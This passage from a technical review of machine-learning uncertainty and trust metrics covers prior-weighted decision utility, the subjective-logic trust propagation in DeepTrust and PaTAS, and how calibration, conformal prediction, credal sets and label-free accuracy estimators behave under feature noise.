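To test it, they trained ten kinds of classifier on each of five small datasets. They ranked the classifiers by each metric and by the utility of the resulting decisions, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. They repeated this 100 times. The medians for the treatment-type decision were as follows.

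| Dataset | Brier score | ECE | AURC | Failure AUROC | Prior-weighted utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank marketing | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The new metric ranks first in every row, but it had an advantage because the costs used to compute the utility came from the metric's own prior. Schneider and colleagues also moved the peak of the cost distribution to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 without changing the metric. The agreement weakened slightly under the larger shifts, but the metric stayed among the best, which partly addresses this concern.

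Failure AUROC scored low in this experiment because it ignores accuracy, and the ten classifiers being compared differ in accuracy. It was bound to track utility poorly wherever utility depends mainly on accuracy, and on the mushroom data higher failure AUROC even tended to go with lower utility. This is good evidence against choosing a model by failure AUROC, but not against using it to compare two scores for the same predictions, which the experiment didn't test.

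Results for other decisions were less consistent. When the task was to pick the k most promising cases from a large pool, the prior-weighted metric agreed perfectly with utility on the mushroom data (τ = 1.00), but its median τ was only 0.24 on heart disease, 0.09 on sonar and −0.11 on ionosphere. On bank marketing, the Brier score was slightly better than the prior-weighted metric (0.63 against 0.62). With more than two classes, the Brier score did about as well as the new metric on the treatment-type decision.

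Schneider and colleagues tested their two metrics in three case studies with costs from outside their own framework. In the first, a wind-farm operator bids electricity into the Belgian market a day ahead and may abstain when the forecast is too uncertain. They trained forecasting models on data from June to November 2024 and calculated the payoffs for December. Their two metrics had the highest median agreement with profit, at τ = 0.16 each, compared with −0.07 for AURC and −0.24 for ECE. But a τ of 0.16 means that only about 58% of model pairs are ranked in the same order as by profit, and the 5th-to-95th percentile ranges of both new metrics include negative values. These results give weak support to their description of the alignment as stable. For credit approval, where a default loses 75% of the credit line, their treatment-type metric agreed best with the financial result. For lending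 a fixed budget to private borrowers, their selection metric came second.

The evidence supports the criticism of generic metrics better than it supports the proposed replacement. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that others have found that good calibration goes with good decisions. Two years earlier, Traub and colleagues had instead argued that benchmarks for method development need a measure that covers all thresholds, and that fixed working points are for applications. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since a prior over costs also averages over thresholds. The two approaches differ in who sets the weights and whether the weights are visible.

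Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting prior-weighted utility alongside the conventional metrics, for at least two kinds of decision and with the prior stated. They warn that somebody could choose the prior to favour a particular model. Their framework also needs a predicted probability for each case, so anyone using a trust value or a distance score must first convert it to a probability, and the result depends on that conversion as well as the score.

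## How trust in training data is carried through to a prediction

The calculation of the trust values in the MNIST table starts with annotations on features and labels. DeepTrust (2020) and PaTAS (2025, since revised) both use subjective logic to carry such annotations through a neural network. Audun Jøsang's 2016 textbook sets out subjective logic as a way to calculate with statements that somebody only partly believes.

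### Opinions and evidence

A *binomial opinion* is about one statement that is either true or false, such as "this label is correct". Besides belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, it has a base rate a, the probability one would give the statement without any evidence (usually 0.5). If r pieces of evidence support the statement and s contradict it, then

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W).

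The constant W, usually 2, sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. The *projected probability*, P = b + a·u, expresses the opinion as a single number.

Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020), in *There Is Hope After All*, use the example of a shopper who finds ten reports that a product is good and ten that it is bad. The opinion is (10/22, 10/22, 2/22), which projects to a probability of 0.5. One good report and one bad one give (1/4, 1/4, 2/4), which also projects to 0.5 but has an uncertainty of 2/4 instead of 2/22. Each opinion corresponds to a distribution over the unknown probability that the product is good, with a standard deviation of 0.10 after twenty reports and 0.22 after two. With no reports, the uncertainty is 1 and the opinion is called *vacuous*.

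Uncertainty in this sense measures only how little evidence there is. Twenty reports give an uncertainty of 2/22 whether they agree or contradict each other. If they conflict, belief and disbelief are both high.

### DeepTrust

Cheng and colleagues modeled DeepTrust on the arithmetic of a neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products and a constant (the bias). DeepTrust attaches an opinion to each of these numbers. It combines the opinions with the subjective-logic operator for "and" where the neuron multiplies, and with averaging fusion where the neuron adds. Averaging fusion merges opinions from two dependent sources about the same statement.

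DeepTrust also assigns output neurons an opinion based on training. It counts an output close enough to its label as positive evidence and any other output as negative evidence, then multiplies the resulting opinion by the opinion on the label. The score therefore partly reflects agreement with the training labels. Whoever collected the data has to supply the opinions on the labels and features. Cheng and colleagues give every data point the same opinion, because in practice one often can't tell which feature or label is damaged.

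Ouattara and colleagues object that the two operators don't fit together. "And" joins two different statements, for example that the weight is reliable and that the input is reliable. Fusion combines two sources' opinions about the same statement, but DeepTrust fuses products about different weights and inputs. They also object that DeepTrust specifies its calculation for only a single layer. This seems too strong, since Cheng and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The gap is in training, because the rule for updating a weight's opinion compares an output with its label, and hidden neurons have no labels.

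### From the inputs to the output in PaTAS

PaTAS runs a second network alongside the original, with one "trust node" per neuron, and leaves the original's predictions unchanged. Each opinion in the second network is about whether a given input, weight or output is supported by reliable evidence.

The first operation is *discounting*. PaTAS treats a weight like a witness who passes on what the input has to offer, and trust in the witness limits how much gets through. If the weight's opinion projects to P and the input's opinion is (b, d, u), the result is

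(P·b, P·d, 1 − P·(b + d)).

For a weight with opinion (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and base rate 0.5, P = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. An input with opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) then contributes (0.6, 0.075, 0.325). DeepTrust's "and" would give (0.58, 0.19, 0.23) for the same pair. Belief is nearly the same, but "and" turns doubt about the weight partly into disbelief, while discounting turns it into uncertainty. An unreliable weight in PaTAS can therefore lower belief in the output but never create disbelief, which can come only from a distrusted input.

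The second operation fuses the contributions of all inputs to a neuron. Suppose a second input has the same opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) but its weight is vacuous, so that P = 0.5 and the contribution is (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). Averaging fusion weights each source by the other's uncertainty:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂), u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂).

This gives a belief of 0.53 and an uncertainty of 0.41, each between the values for the two contributions. *Cumulative* fusion, which adds up the evidence behind the two opinions, would give 0.66 and 0.26. Ouattara and colleagues avoid it because the evidence would grow with the number of inputs. An opinion with uncertainty 0.5 stands for two pieces of evidence, so for a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, 784 such opinions would add up to 1,568 pieces. The resulting uncertainty would be about 0.001, even if little were known about any single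 pixel.

The fused opinion passes unchanged through the activation function and becomes an input to the next layer. If every weight has a projected probability of 0.9 and the inputs are fully trusted, belief is 0.9 after one layer, 0.81 after two and 0.35 after ten. A trust value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network's depth. Ouattara and colleagues recommend first measuring a healthy reference level on the same architecture, then acting on drops relative to that level. The base rate also affects the trust value. A weight about which nothing is known passes on half of the belief at a base rate of 0.5 and would pass on nine tenths at 0.9. They keep the base rate at 0.5 and have not systematically studied other values.

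### How training changes the trust in a weight

All weights start with vacuous opinions. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its *gradient*, which measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes. After every batch of training examples, PaTAS does the following.

1. It combines the opinions on the batch's labels into one.
2. For each neuron, it counts the incoming weights. Gradients smaller than a threshold ε are positive evidence and the others negative. If a neuron has 30 incoming weights and 24 of the gradients are small, the opinion is (24/32, 6/32, 2/32).
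3. It conditions this opinion on the labels. If the labels are right, the opinion stands. If they are wrong, the gradients show nothing and the opinion is vacuous. The *deduction* operator mixes the two cases according to the trust in the labels.
4. It averages the result into the existing opinion on each incoming weight.
5. It multiplies that opinion by a pessimistic combination of the input and label opinions, taking the lower belief and the higher disbelief of the two.

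Steps 2 and 3 rest on the idea that if a weight still needs large corrections late in training, the data don't support it. This is a reason to distrust the weight only if the data are trustworthy. The published account is inconsistent about small gradients. In the text of an appendix, Ouattara and colleagues write that the neuron is trusted regardless of the labels, but their table lists it as "uncertain" for unknown and distrusted labels. For distrusted labels, the table fits step 3 better than the text does.

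Step 4 quickly reduces the influence of old opinions. Ouattara and colleagues prove that, for a steady stream of evidence, each averaging step eventually halves the remaining distance to the new opinion. At that rate, an old opinion counts for about a thousandth after ten batches, and one pass through MNIST in batches of 128 takes 469 batches. So the final trust in a weight probably reflects the end of training much more than earlier batches.

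Step 5 uses the annotation a second time, independently of the gradients. With base rates of 0.5, multiplying by a vacuous opinion cuts belief to a third of its value. Labels marked "unknown" therefore lower the trust in every weight after every batch, even if all gradients are tiny. If the code follows the printed rule, a network with "unknown" labels could hardly reach 0.998 on clean data, so the change in annotation probably accounts for at least part of the unexplained first drop in the MNIST table.

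Disbelief also builds up in step 5. With a label opinion whose disbelief is 0.1, ten multiplications alone would produce a disbelief of 0.65. Ouattara and colleagues regard this buildup as a deliberate fail-safe. The averaging in step 4 counteracts it, and they do not establish what level the two steps together lead to, although in their experiments trust stayed within a narrow band once accuracy had converged.

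The trust update slowed training from 2,200 steps per second to about 7, but it can also run after training as a replay.

### One input, one path

The calculation so far gives the same trust value for every equally trusted input. To assess a single prediction, PaTAS records which neurons the input activates and builds a temporary trust network from only those neurons. Two images can get different trust values from the same trained network because their predictions use different weights. In practice, most neurons are active to some degree, so PaTAS can also keep only the strongly activated ones or weight them by activation. In convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter over the whole image, it weights each filter by the share of positions where its output was positive.

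In the output opinion, belief is evidence that the prediction rests on reliable inputs and weights, disbelief is evidence that it rests on distrusted inputs, and uncertainty is the lack of evidence either way. Ouattara and colleagues state that the opinion is "neither a probability of correctness nor an out-of-distribution score", though it can correlate with both. The trust calculation doesn't measure how close the decision was, so a clean image of a handwritten 4 that looks like a 9 can get high trust when the weights are well supported, even though the network can easily misclassify it.

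For comparisons with uncertainty scores, they therefore bring the network's confidence back in. They multiply the path trust by the input trust to get a factor P and report

P × confidence + (1 − P)/K,

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.98, this gives 0.89 for P = 0.9 and 0.54 for P = 0.5. If P is the same for all images, the formula ranks them exactly as confidence does. Any advantage or disadvantage in ranking errors has to come from differences in P between images.

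### Where the opinions on inputs and labels come from

PaTAS takes opinions on features and labels as given. The most informative source for these opinions is provenance, a record of how reliable the data's origin has been. If checks of a sensor found 95 good readings and 5 faulty ones, its readings would get the opinion (0.93, 0.05, 0.02). Two of the PaTAS experiments use an oracle assignment instead of such a record.

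For labels, the evidence can come from annotators. In *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues compare each annotator's answer with a reference label, usually the majority vote. An answer within a chosen distance of the reference is positive evidence, and any other answer is negative evidence. If 46 of 50 annotators agree with the label, the resulting opinion has belief 0.885, disbelief 0.077 and uncertainty 0.038. If there are only five annotators and all of them agree, belief is just 5/7 = 0.71, because five answers are little evidence.

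They tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and found a correlation of −1.00 between belief and disagreement among annotators. When r of n annotators choose a label, its belief is r/(n + 2) and disagreement is 1 − r/n, so with n fixed, each is a linear function of the other and the correlation must be −1.00. It is therefore not evidence that low belief goes with wrong labels. If 46 of 50 annotators make the same mistake, the wrong label gets a belief of 0.885. Counting agreement across images in the same way gives an opinion on each annotator, but it has the same weakness, since an annotator who is right when the majority is wrong looks unreliable.

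An opinion can also be about a whole dataset. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) break the statement "the dataset is not biased" into "it is accurate" and "it is representative", and measure one part of the second, class balance. In their first method, belief and disbelief depend on the share of classes whose frequency is within a tolerance η of 1/K, the ideal for K classes. Uncertainty depends on how the dataset's size compares with a theoretical estimate of how many examples the model needs. For a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes, belief, disbelief and uncertainty were (0.50, 0.11, 0.39), and (0.64, 0, 0.36) after they added synthetic examples of the rarer signs. The network's overall accuracy was 95% with and without the added examples.

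They chose η = 0.02 because the opinion hardly changes around that value. With 43 classes, however, this counts a class as balanced if it has anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3% of the data, a thirteenfold range. Their second method, which suits data from many contributors, computes the entropy of each contributor's class frequencies and counts the contributor as positive evidence if the entropy exceeds a threshold. Uncertainty then falls as the number of contributors grows, from 2/12 for ten to 2/102 for a hundred. Neither method identifies which examples to distrust, so using such an opinion in PaTAS would require giving every label the same annotation.

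The mapping from evidence to opinions can also be applied to a network's outputs alone. In *Quantifying Calibration Error in Neural Networks through Evidence-Based Theory*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2024) sort the predicted probabilities for each class into ten clusters, much as for ECE. In their algorithm, the number of correct predictions in a cluster is the positive evidence, and the gap between that number and the number expected from the cluster's midpoint is the negative evidence. For example, 100 predictions between 0.9 and 1.0 should include 95 correct ones. If 80 are correct, r = 80 and s = 15, and the opinion is (0.82, 0.15, 0.02). Adding up the evidence over clusters and classes gives one opinion on the network. (Elsewhere they define the positive evidence as the midpoint itself, which doesn't match their formula for the total.) The method needs a test set with correct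 labels, and its result describes the network's calibration rather than its training data.

### Conformity to the training data

If nobody knows anything about the source of an input, its opinion can come from a comparison with the training data. Ouattara and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature over the training set. For a new value x, the standardized deviation is z = |x − μ|/σ, and the conformity is

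g = exp(−½ × max(z − 1, 0)²).

Values within one standard deviation of the mean have full conformity (g = 1). Conformity falls to 0.61 at two standard deviations, 0.14 at three and 0.01 at four. The standard deviation σ has a lower limit of 2% of the range that nearly all the feature values span, so that a tiny change in a nearly constant pixel does not produce a low conformity score.

Each feature supplies 50·w·g pieces of positive evidence and 50·w·(1 − g) pieces of negative evidence. The weight w is at most 64 and is large for features that vary little in training. On MNIST the largest weight was 52, so a pixel with that weight can count as much as 52 ordinary ones. Pixels near the border get large weights because they are black in almost every training image, which explains why a patch in the corner is so easy to detect with this score.

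For a decision about the whole input, the method adds up the evidence from all features. The total is 50 times the sum of the weights, so it is the same for every input. On MNIST, half of the 784 pixels have a weight of 1 or more, so the total is at least 19,600 pieces of evidence and the uncertainty is at most 0.0001. In effect, the input trust is a weighted average of the conformities, and its uncertainty stays this low even for an image unlike anything in the training set. Adding the evidence also assumes that the pixels are independent, although neighbouring pixels usually change together.

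Because the formula scores each feature separately, it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. An adversarial perturbation that keeps every pixel within one standard deviation of its mean does not lower conformity. Such attacks are outside the threat model of PaTAS, which covers poisoned training data. Ouattara and colleagues also warn that the score needs images in which the object is always in the same place. In ordinary photographs, almost any pixel can have almost any value, so few values look unusual. One can check this on the training data before training a model by counting the features with a high weight.

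### Gradients, the threshold and the size of the weights

The step from gradients to trust looks like the weakest part of the method. By the chain rule, the gradient of a weight is the neuron's error signal times the input to that weight. If the input is zero, the gradient is zero, and PaTAS counts a zero gradient as positive evidence. The weights attached to the black border pixels of MNIST receive almost no corrections, so they raise the trust in their neuron even though they have learned almost nothing from training.

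Gradients also become small when a network has learned the wrong thing. In the breast-cancer experiment with every label wrong, the network fitted its training labels about as well as a clean network did, so the gradients can't have been much use for detecting the wrong labels. The trust value still fell to zero, because the annotation marked the labels as distrusted. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that gradient size is a proxy and that learning-rate schedules, noise between batches and flat regions of the loss can distort it. They claim that the method is informative for classes and paths, but not that the opinion on a single weight measures that weight's reliability.

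The threshold ε determines what counts as a large correction. On cleanly labelled MNIST, trust was 0.57 at ε = 0.001 and 0.989 at every value tried from 0.05 to 1, which Ouattara and colleagues describe as a broad plateau. The plateau is reassuring if the gradients still affect trust there, but trust would also stop changing once ε exceeded practically every gradient, and the gradients would then carry no information. The sweep can't rule this out because it used only trusted training data. Repeating it on corrupted labels would show whether trust on the plateau still separates good training from bad. For new tasks, Ouattara and colleagues suggest setting ε to a fixed multiple of each layer's median gradient early in training, which doesn't require the test errors.

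Even when all gradients are below ε, the maximum belief a neuron can reach in step 2 depends on its number of incoming weights. It is 16/18 = 0.89 for a neuron with 16 weights and 0.98 for one with 128. This may partly explain why Ouattara and colleagues found slightly higher trust for wider networks on MNIST.

The trust calculation doesn't use the size of the weights. Ouattara and colleagues introduce their method with a formula for rent, 10 × size + 100 × rooms. For a flat of 50 square metres with two rooms, the size contributes 500 and the rooms 200. If the second weight were 0.1 instead of 100, the rooms would contribute only 0.2, but with the same opinions the trust in the result would not change. They defend this choice on the grounds that trust should reflect where the numbers came from rather than how much they influence the output. This makes trust less useful for predicting errors,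 because a broken sensor that barely affects the output lowers trust as much as one that decides the prediction, although only the second is likely to cause a mistake. Weighting paths by activation partly corrects this, and they leave a version that fully accounts for weight and activation size to future work.

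## Prediction uncertainty under feature noise

Noise can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy while leaving its confidence almost unchanged. For example, suppose a single feature x is normally distributed with mean −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The true log-odds of the second class (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the first) are 8x. Suppose the classifier has learned these log-odds exactly, and noise at test time raises the standard deviation to 1 or 2.

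| Standard deviation of x | Error rate | Mean confidence | True log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (as in training) | 2.3% | 0.977 | 8x |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.958 | 2x |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.970 | x/2 |

The classifier's *overconfidence* is the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy. This gap grows from 0 to 0.12 and then to 0.28, because the classifier's confidence is low only near x = 0 and strong noise moves most points far from there. Between the last two rows, mean confidence rises while the error rate doubles.

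Confidence still ranks predictions correctly at every noise level, because errors are more frequent the closer x is to zero. Rejecting the least confident predictions first is therefore still the best policy. Dividing the classifier's log-odds by 4 in the second row, or by 16 in the third, would make the confidences correct. But temperature scaling fits a single constant, usually on clean data, where the right constant is 1.

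Real networks' confidence usually falls as inputs get noisier, but it falls too slowly, and how slowly depends on the method and the dataset.

### The severity sweep

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) established the usual way to measure this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained and, where needed, calibrated each model on clean data, then tested it without further changes at several severities of data shift. They compared plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. The data included rotated and shifted MNIST digits, corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), news texts and advertising clicks.

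Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift became more severe. Good calibration on clean data didn't guarantee good calibration on shifted data, most clearly with temperature scaling. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. Variational inference looked promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but was hard to get working on larger problems.

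Seven years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard, but they grade methods by calibration and by detection of inputs from outside the training distribution. Neither criterion measures how well a method ranks predictions by their risk of error, and on that task Jaeger and colleagues had found no method that beat plain confidence across several kinds of shift. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, ran sweeps of the same design and found that disagreement within ensembles hardly grows as accuracy falls. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, which concerned the ensemble's averaged probabilities, because averaging can improve the confidence values even if disagreement among the members is a poor warning signal.

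### Detecting the corruption

Much recent work on uncertainty scores reports how well they separate corrupted images from clean ones. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) propose DAPPr, a network based on possibility theory. This theory gives each hypothesis a plausibility, the highest of which must be 1. Complete ignorance is represented by giving every hypothesis a 1, which isn't possible with probabilities because they must sum to 1. Like an evidential network, DAPPr outputs one positive number per class, and training penalizes large numbers for the wrong classes.

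The metric is AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected cases that belong to the target group, here the clean images, and AUPR averages it as the selection grows to include the whole group. Random scores get an AUPR of roughly the target group's share of the data, which is 50 out of 100 with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images. The results below are averages over 19 types of corruption of CIFAR-10.

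| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain confidence | 56.4 | 65.9 | 75.0 |
| Original evidential network | 54.8 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| Flexible evidential network | 59.0 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| DAPPr | 58.8 | 69.8 | 79.7 |

DAPPr scores highest from severity 2 upwards. Plain confidence shows most of the same rise with severity, gaining 18.6 points between severities 1 and 5 compared with 20.9 for DAPPr. The original evidential network does worse than plain confidence at every severity.

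Someone who wants to predict errors shouldn't hope for a high value in this table. Suppose a model misclassifies 8% of clean images and 30% of corrupted ones, and a perfect score gives 1 to every wrong prediction and 0 to every right one. That score's AUROC for telling corrupted images from clean ones is only ½ + (0.30 − 0.08)/2 = 0.61. A score could do better on this test only by raising the uncertainty of corrupted images that the model classifies correctly.

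Ni and colleagues measure error ranking, but on clean test images. On CIFAR-10, DAPPr gets an AUPR of 99.2, with correct predictions as the positive class. The network classifies 92.0% of the images correctly, so a random ranking would get about 92. This AUPR is also a poor fit for comparing severity levels, because it would fall with accuracy even if the ranking stayed equally good. Computing failure AUROC separately at each severity level would avoid this problem.

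A second evidential design, *GEM-FI*, shows how much detection and error-ranking performance can differ. Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026) combine several evidential output layers with a learned signal, called energy, that should reduce the evidence for unfamiliar inputs. They switched these parts on one at a time in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Detection here means telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

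| Parts in use | Accuracy | AUPR, error ranking | AUPR, detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy gate and several output layers | 93.3% | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| + penalty and reweighting for unstable layers | 93.6% | 84.4 | 75.0 |
| + training on the energy itself | 93.7% | 91.2 | 94.9 |
| + training on entropy (full model) | 93.8% | 99.9 | 92.6 |

The third row has the best detection in the table. Its error-ranking AUPR of 91.2 is lower than the roughly 93.7 that a random order would give, so the network's mistakes tended to get *higher* confidence than its correct predictions. This assumes that correct predictions are the target group, which fits the values that Mohammed and colleagues list for older methods. Adding the entropy term corrected the ranking but made detection somewhat worse. The experiment shows that good detection is not evidence of good error ranking, but none of these images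 had added noise, so it can't show how the full model ranks errors on corrupted images.

The calibration figures also need care. Mohammed and colleagues report a Brier score of 1.27 (times 100) for a simpler version of their model with 93.3% accuracy, and they attribute the low value to very sharp predictions. When the score is summed over all classes, as is usual, each wrong prediction adds at least 0.5 before averaging, because the true class can have no more than half of the probability. With 6.7% errors, the average times 100 can't be below 3.3. Either this figure uses a different version of the score from the values of 14 to 27 that they list for most older methods, or it is wrong.

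### Prediction sets under noise

A *conformal* method turns a classifier's output into a list of possible classes. It can score each class by its lead, the raw output for that class minus the highest raw output among the others. Using a calibration set with known labels, the method finds the lead that 80% of the true classes reach. For a new image, it lists every class whose lead is at least that large. If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, at least 80% of the lists contain the true class on average. The share of lists that contain the true class is their *coverage* (for a user who rejects uncertain predictions, coverage instead means the share of predictions kept).

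In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) changed the appearance of test images, added Gaussian noise of strength σ, and measured coverage and list length over five runs. Dividing coverage by average length gives the share of listed classes that are correct.

| Data and noise | Coverage, calibrated on clean data | Average length | Listed classes that are correct | Average length, calibrated on noisy data |
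| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, σ = 0.7 | 72.1% | 0.73 | 99% | 0.81 |
| MNIST, σ = 1.6 | 37.2% | 0.45 | 83% | 3.18 |
| MNIST, σ = 2.0 | 23.9% | 0.41 | 58% | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.3 | 75.9% | 0.91 | 83% | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.9 | 51.5% | 0.86 | 60% | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.5 | 30.0% | 0.83 | 36% | 5.06 |

The average list length can fall below one because some lists are empty. If the network is right on more than 80% of the calibration images, the required lead is positive. Only the predicted class can have a positive lead, so each list contains either that class or nothing.

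The low coverage therefore has different causes in the two datasets. On noisy MNIST images, more than half of the lists are empty at σ = 1.6 and above, so the network's lead shrinks and an empty list works as a warning. On CIFAR-10, the average length barely changes while the share of correct classes falls from 83% to 36%. The network is overconfident there, since its lead stays at a level that used to mean it was probably right. In both datasets the lists get shorter as the error rate rises, so a short list is not a sign of certainty here.

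Calibrating on noisy images restores coverage, but the lists grow about fivefold on CIFAR-10 and nearly sevenfold on MNIST. Their size tracks the difficulty of the images well, but calibration requires labelled images at each noise level, which could be used to measure the error rate directly.

Siahkali and colleagues also calibrated on noisy images, using the network's own predictions in place of the labels. They prove that the average length is then about 0.8 under any shift, so it can't track error. But these lists are useful for checking the *ranking*, because they pick out the 80% of images with the largest lead, while the clean calibration picks out a smaller group on MNIST. At σ = 2.0, the network is right 58% of the time on the 41% of MNIST images with the largest lead and, subtracting one result from the other, about 24% of the time on the next 39%. At σ = 1.6, the corresponding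 accuracies are 83% and 40%. So, much as in the one-feature example, the lead is still quite informative about which predictions to check first, even when noise makes it useless as a fixed standard.

Siahkali and colleagues' own remedy works without labels, except for a labelled clean set used to choose an entropy cut-off. It keeps the network's prediction as the label where entropy is low and substitutes a random class where entropy is high. Random classes usually have poor leads, which lowers the requirement and lengthens the lists. On CIFAR-10, average length rose from 1.46 to 3.84 and then 4.84 as the noise grew, while coverage was 90%, 91% and 78%. On MNIST, average length rose from 0.97 to 2.65, then fell to 2.27 at the strongest noise, where coverage dropped to 53%. The method relies on entropy to detect noise, so it probably inherits the network's overconfidence when entropy doesn't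 rise enough. They prove only that its coverage is never worse than it would be with the network's own predictions as labels.

On CIFAR-10, the lists from an older method that uses no target labels and rescales the scores by entropy grew much less, from an average of 0.95 classes to 1.24, while coverage dropped from 77% to 39%. A third method kept coverage at 97% or more on MNIST, but its lists averaged more than eight of the ten digits.

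### Sets of probabilities

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data. One can describe it by a lower and an upper probability for each class and measure its size by the average difference between the two. In an ensemble, the lower and upper probabilities can be the lowest and highest that any member gives to the class.

Löhr and colleagues compared six such methods with their own on BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of blood cells, and on CIFAR-10. They used 11 types of corruption for the blood cells and 15 for CIFAR-10, each at five severities, with three training runs. On the blood cells, accuracy fell considerably, but the older methods' sets grew only slightly, while the new method's sets grew much more. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. The new method's behavior comes close to what a laboratory would want from an uncertainty score,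 because a worn lens or a badly stained slide should raise the uncertainty along with the error rate.

In the older methods, the size of the set depends mostly on how much networks trained on the same data disagree. If noise causes the same error in all of them, they still agree. The problem was worse on other kinds of images. With one ensemble method, a blood-cell classifier was nearly always *more* uncertain about blood cells than about breast scans (detection AUROC 0.025).

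The new method instead finds training images near the test image in the network's internal representation. Each one counts as evidence for its class, with a weight that shrinks from 1 towards 0 as distance increases. If all the evidence is for one class and its total weight is e, the size of the credal set is 1 − 0.95^(1/e) at the setting Löhr and colleagues use. This is 0.05 for e = 1, 0.40 for e = 0.1 and 0.99 for e = 0.01, so the set quickly becomes very large as an image is pushed away from all training images.

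The formula also implies that the method will miss errors on familiar images near a decision boundary. If a total weight of 50 is split evenly between two classes, the prediction is no better than chance, but the probability limits are 0.477 and 0.523, a set size of only 0.045. By set size alone, this image looks slightly safer than one with a single unit of evidence, all for one class. Set size measures how unfamiliar an image is, so catching these errors requires a second score, such as confidence.

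The severity sweep can't detect this weakness. It averages over all images and corruption types at each severity, which leaves six points per method, including one for clean images. Severity alone would track accuracy just as well across those points.

Löhr and colleagues also tested whether the larger sets lead to better decisions. On PathMNIST, a dataset of colon tissue images, they used the sets to produce more cautious probabilities and measured the average loss over the worst 1%, 5% or 20% of predictions. Their method matched or beat the alternatives at all three levels. But this measure also favours predictions that are cautious on every image. In a further test, predictions close to equal probabilities for all classes also did well on the worst cases but had a high average loss over all predictions, so the two losses should be reported together.

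### Estimating accuracy without labels

Suppose a hospital installs a classifier and has thousands of new, unlabeled images. Several methods are designed to estimate the classifier's error rate from its outputs alone.

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the mean confidence. A common correction takes the known accuracy on clean data and subtracts the drop in mean confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a threshold instead:

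1. Measure the error rate on labelled clean data that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which exactly that share of the clean predictions falls.
3. On the new data, count the share of predictions below the same threshold. This is the estimated error rate.

If 5% of predictions on clean data are wrong and 5% have a confidence below 0.6, then 0.6 is the threshold. If 20% of predictions on new data fall below it, the estimated error rate is 20%. The share of predictions below the threshold has to match the error rate, but those predictions don't have to be the wrong ones. In the paper's experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

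All three methods fail on the one-feature example. For the two noisy conditions, mean confidence gives estimated error rates of 4.2% and 3.0%, with or without the correction, and the threshold method gives 5.0% and 3.6%. The actual error rates are 15.9% and 30.9%, so the estimates are far too low and rank the two conditions in the wrong order.

The spread of predicted classes can also help predict model error. Noise often pushes a network towards a few classes, and its confidence in them may be very high. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) combines confidence and spread in one number. It puts the predicted probabilities into a matrix with one row per image and one column per class, and computes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For four images and two classes, fully confident predictions split two and two give 2.83, the maximum.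 Fully confident predictions of a single class give 2.00, although their mean confidence is the same, and four 50/50 predictions give 1.41.

Spread helps only if the true classes are reasonably balanced. If nearly all new patients have the same condition, a good classifier will also predict one class most of the time. Spread also wouldn't help in the one-feature example, because the noise sends the same number of points to each side.

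Studies of such estimators often report the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy across many shifted datasets. This correlation can be high even if every estimate greatly overstates accuracy.

Garg and colleagues prove that these methods, however refined, need an assumption about the shift, because the same unlabelled images are compatible with different true labels. In a two-class problem, for example, swapping every true label in the new data changes a model's accuracy from 90% to 10% but leaves its inputs and outputs unchanged. An estimator that uses only those inputs and outputs must give the same accuracy estimate in both cases.

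Feature noise generally violates the common assumption that an input has the same class probabilities before and after the shift. In the one-feature example, the probability of the second class at x = 1 is 0.9997 on clean data and 0.62 at the highest noise level.

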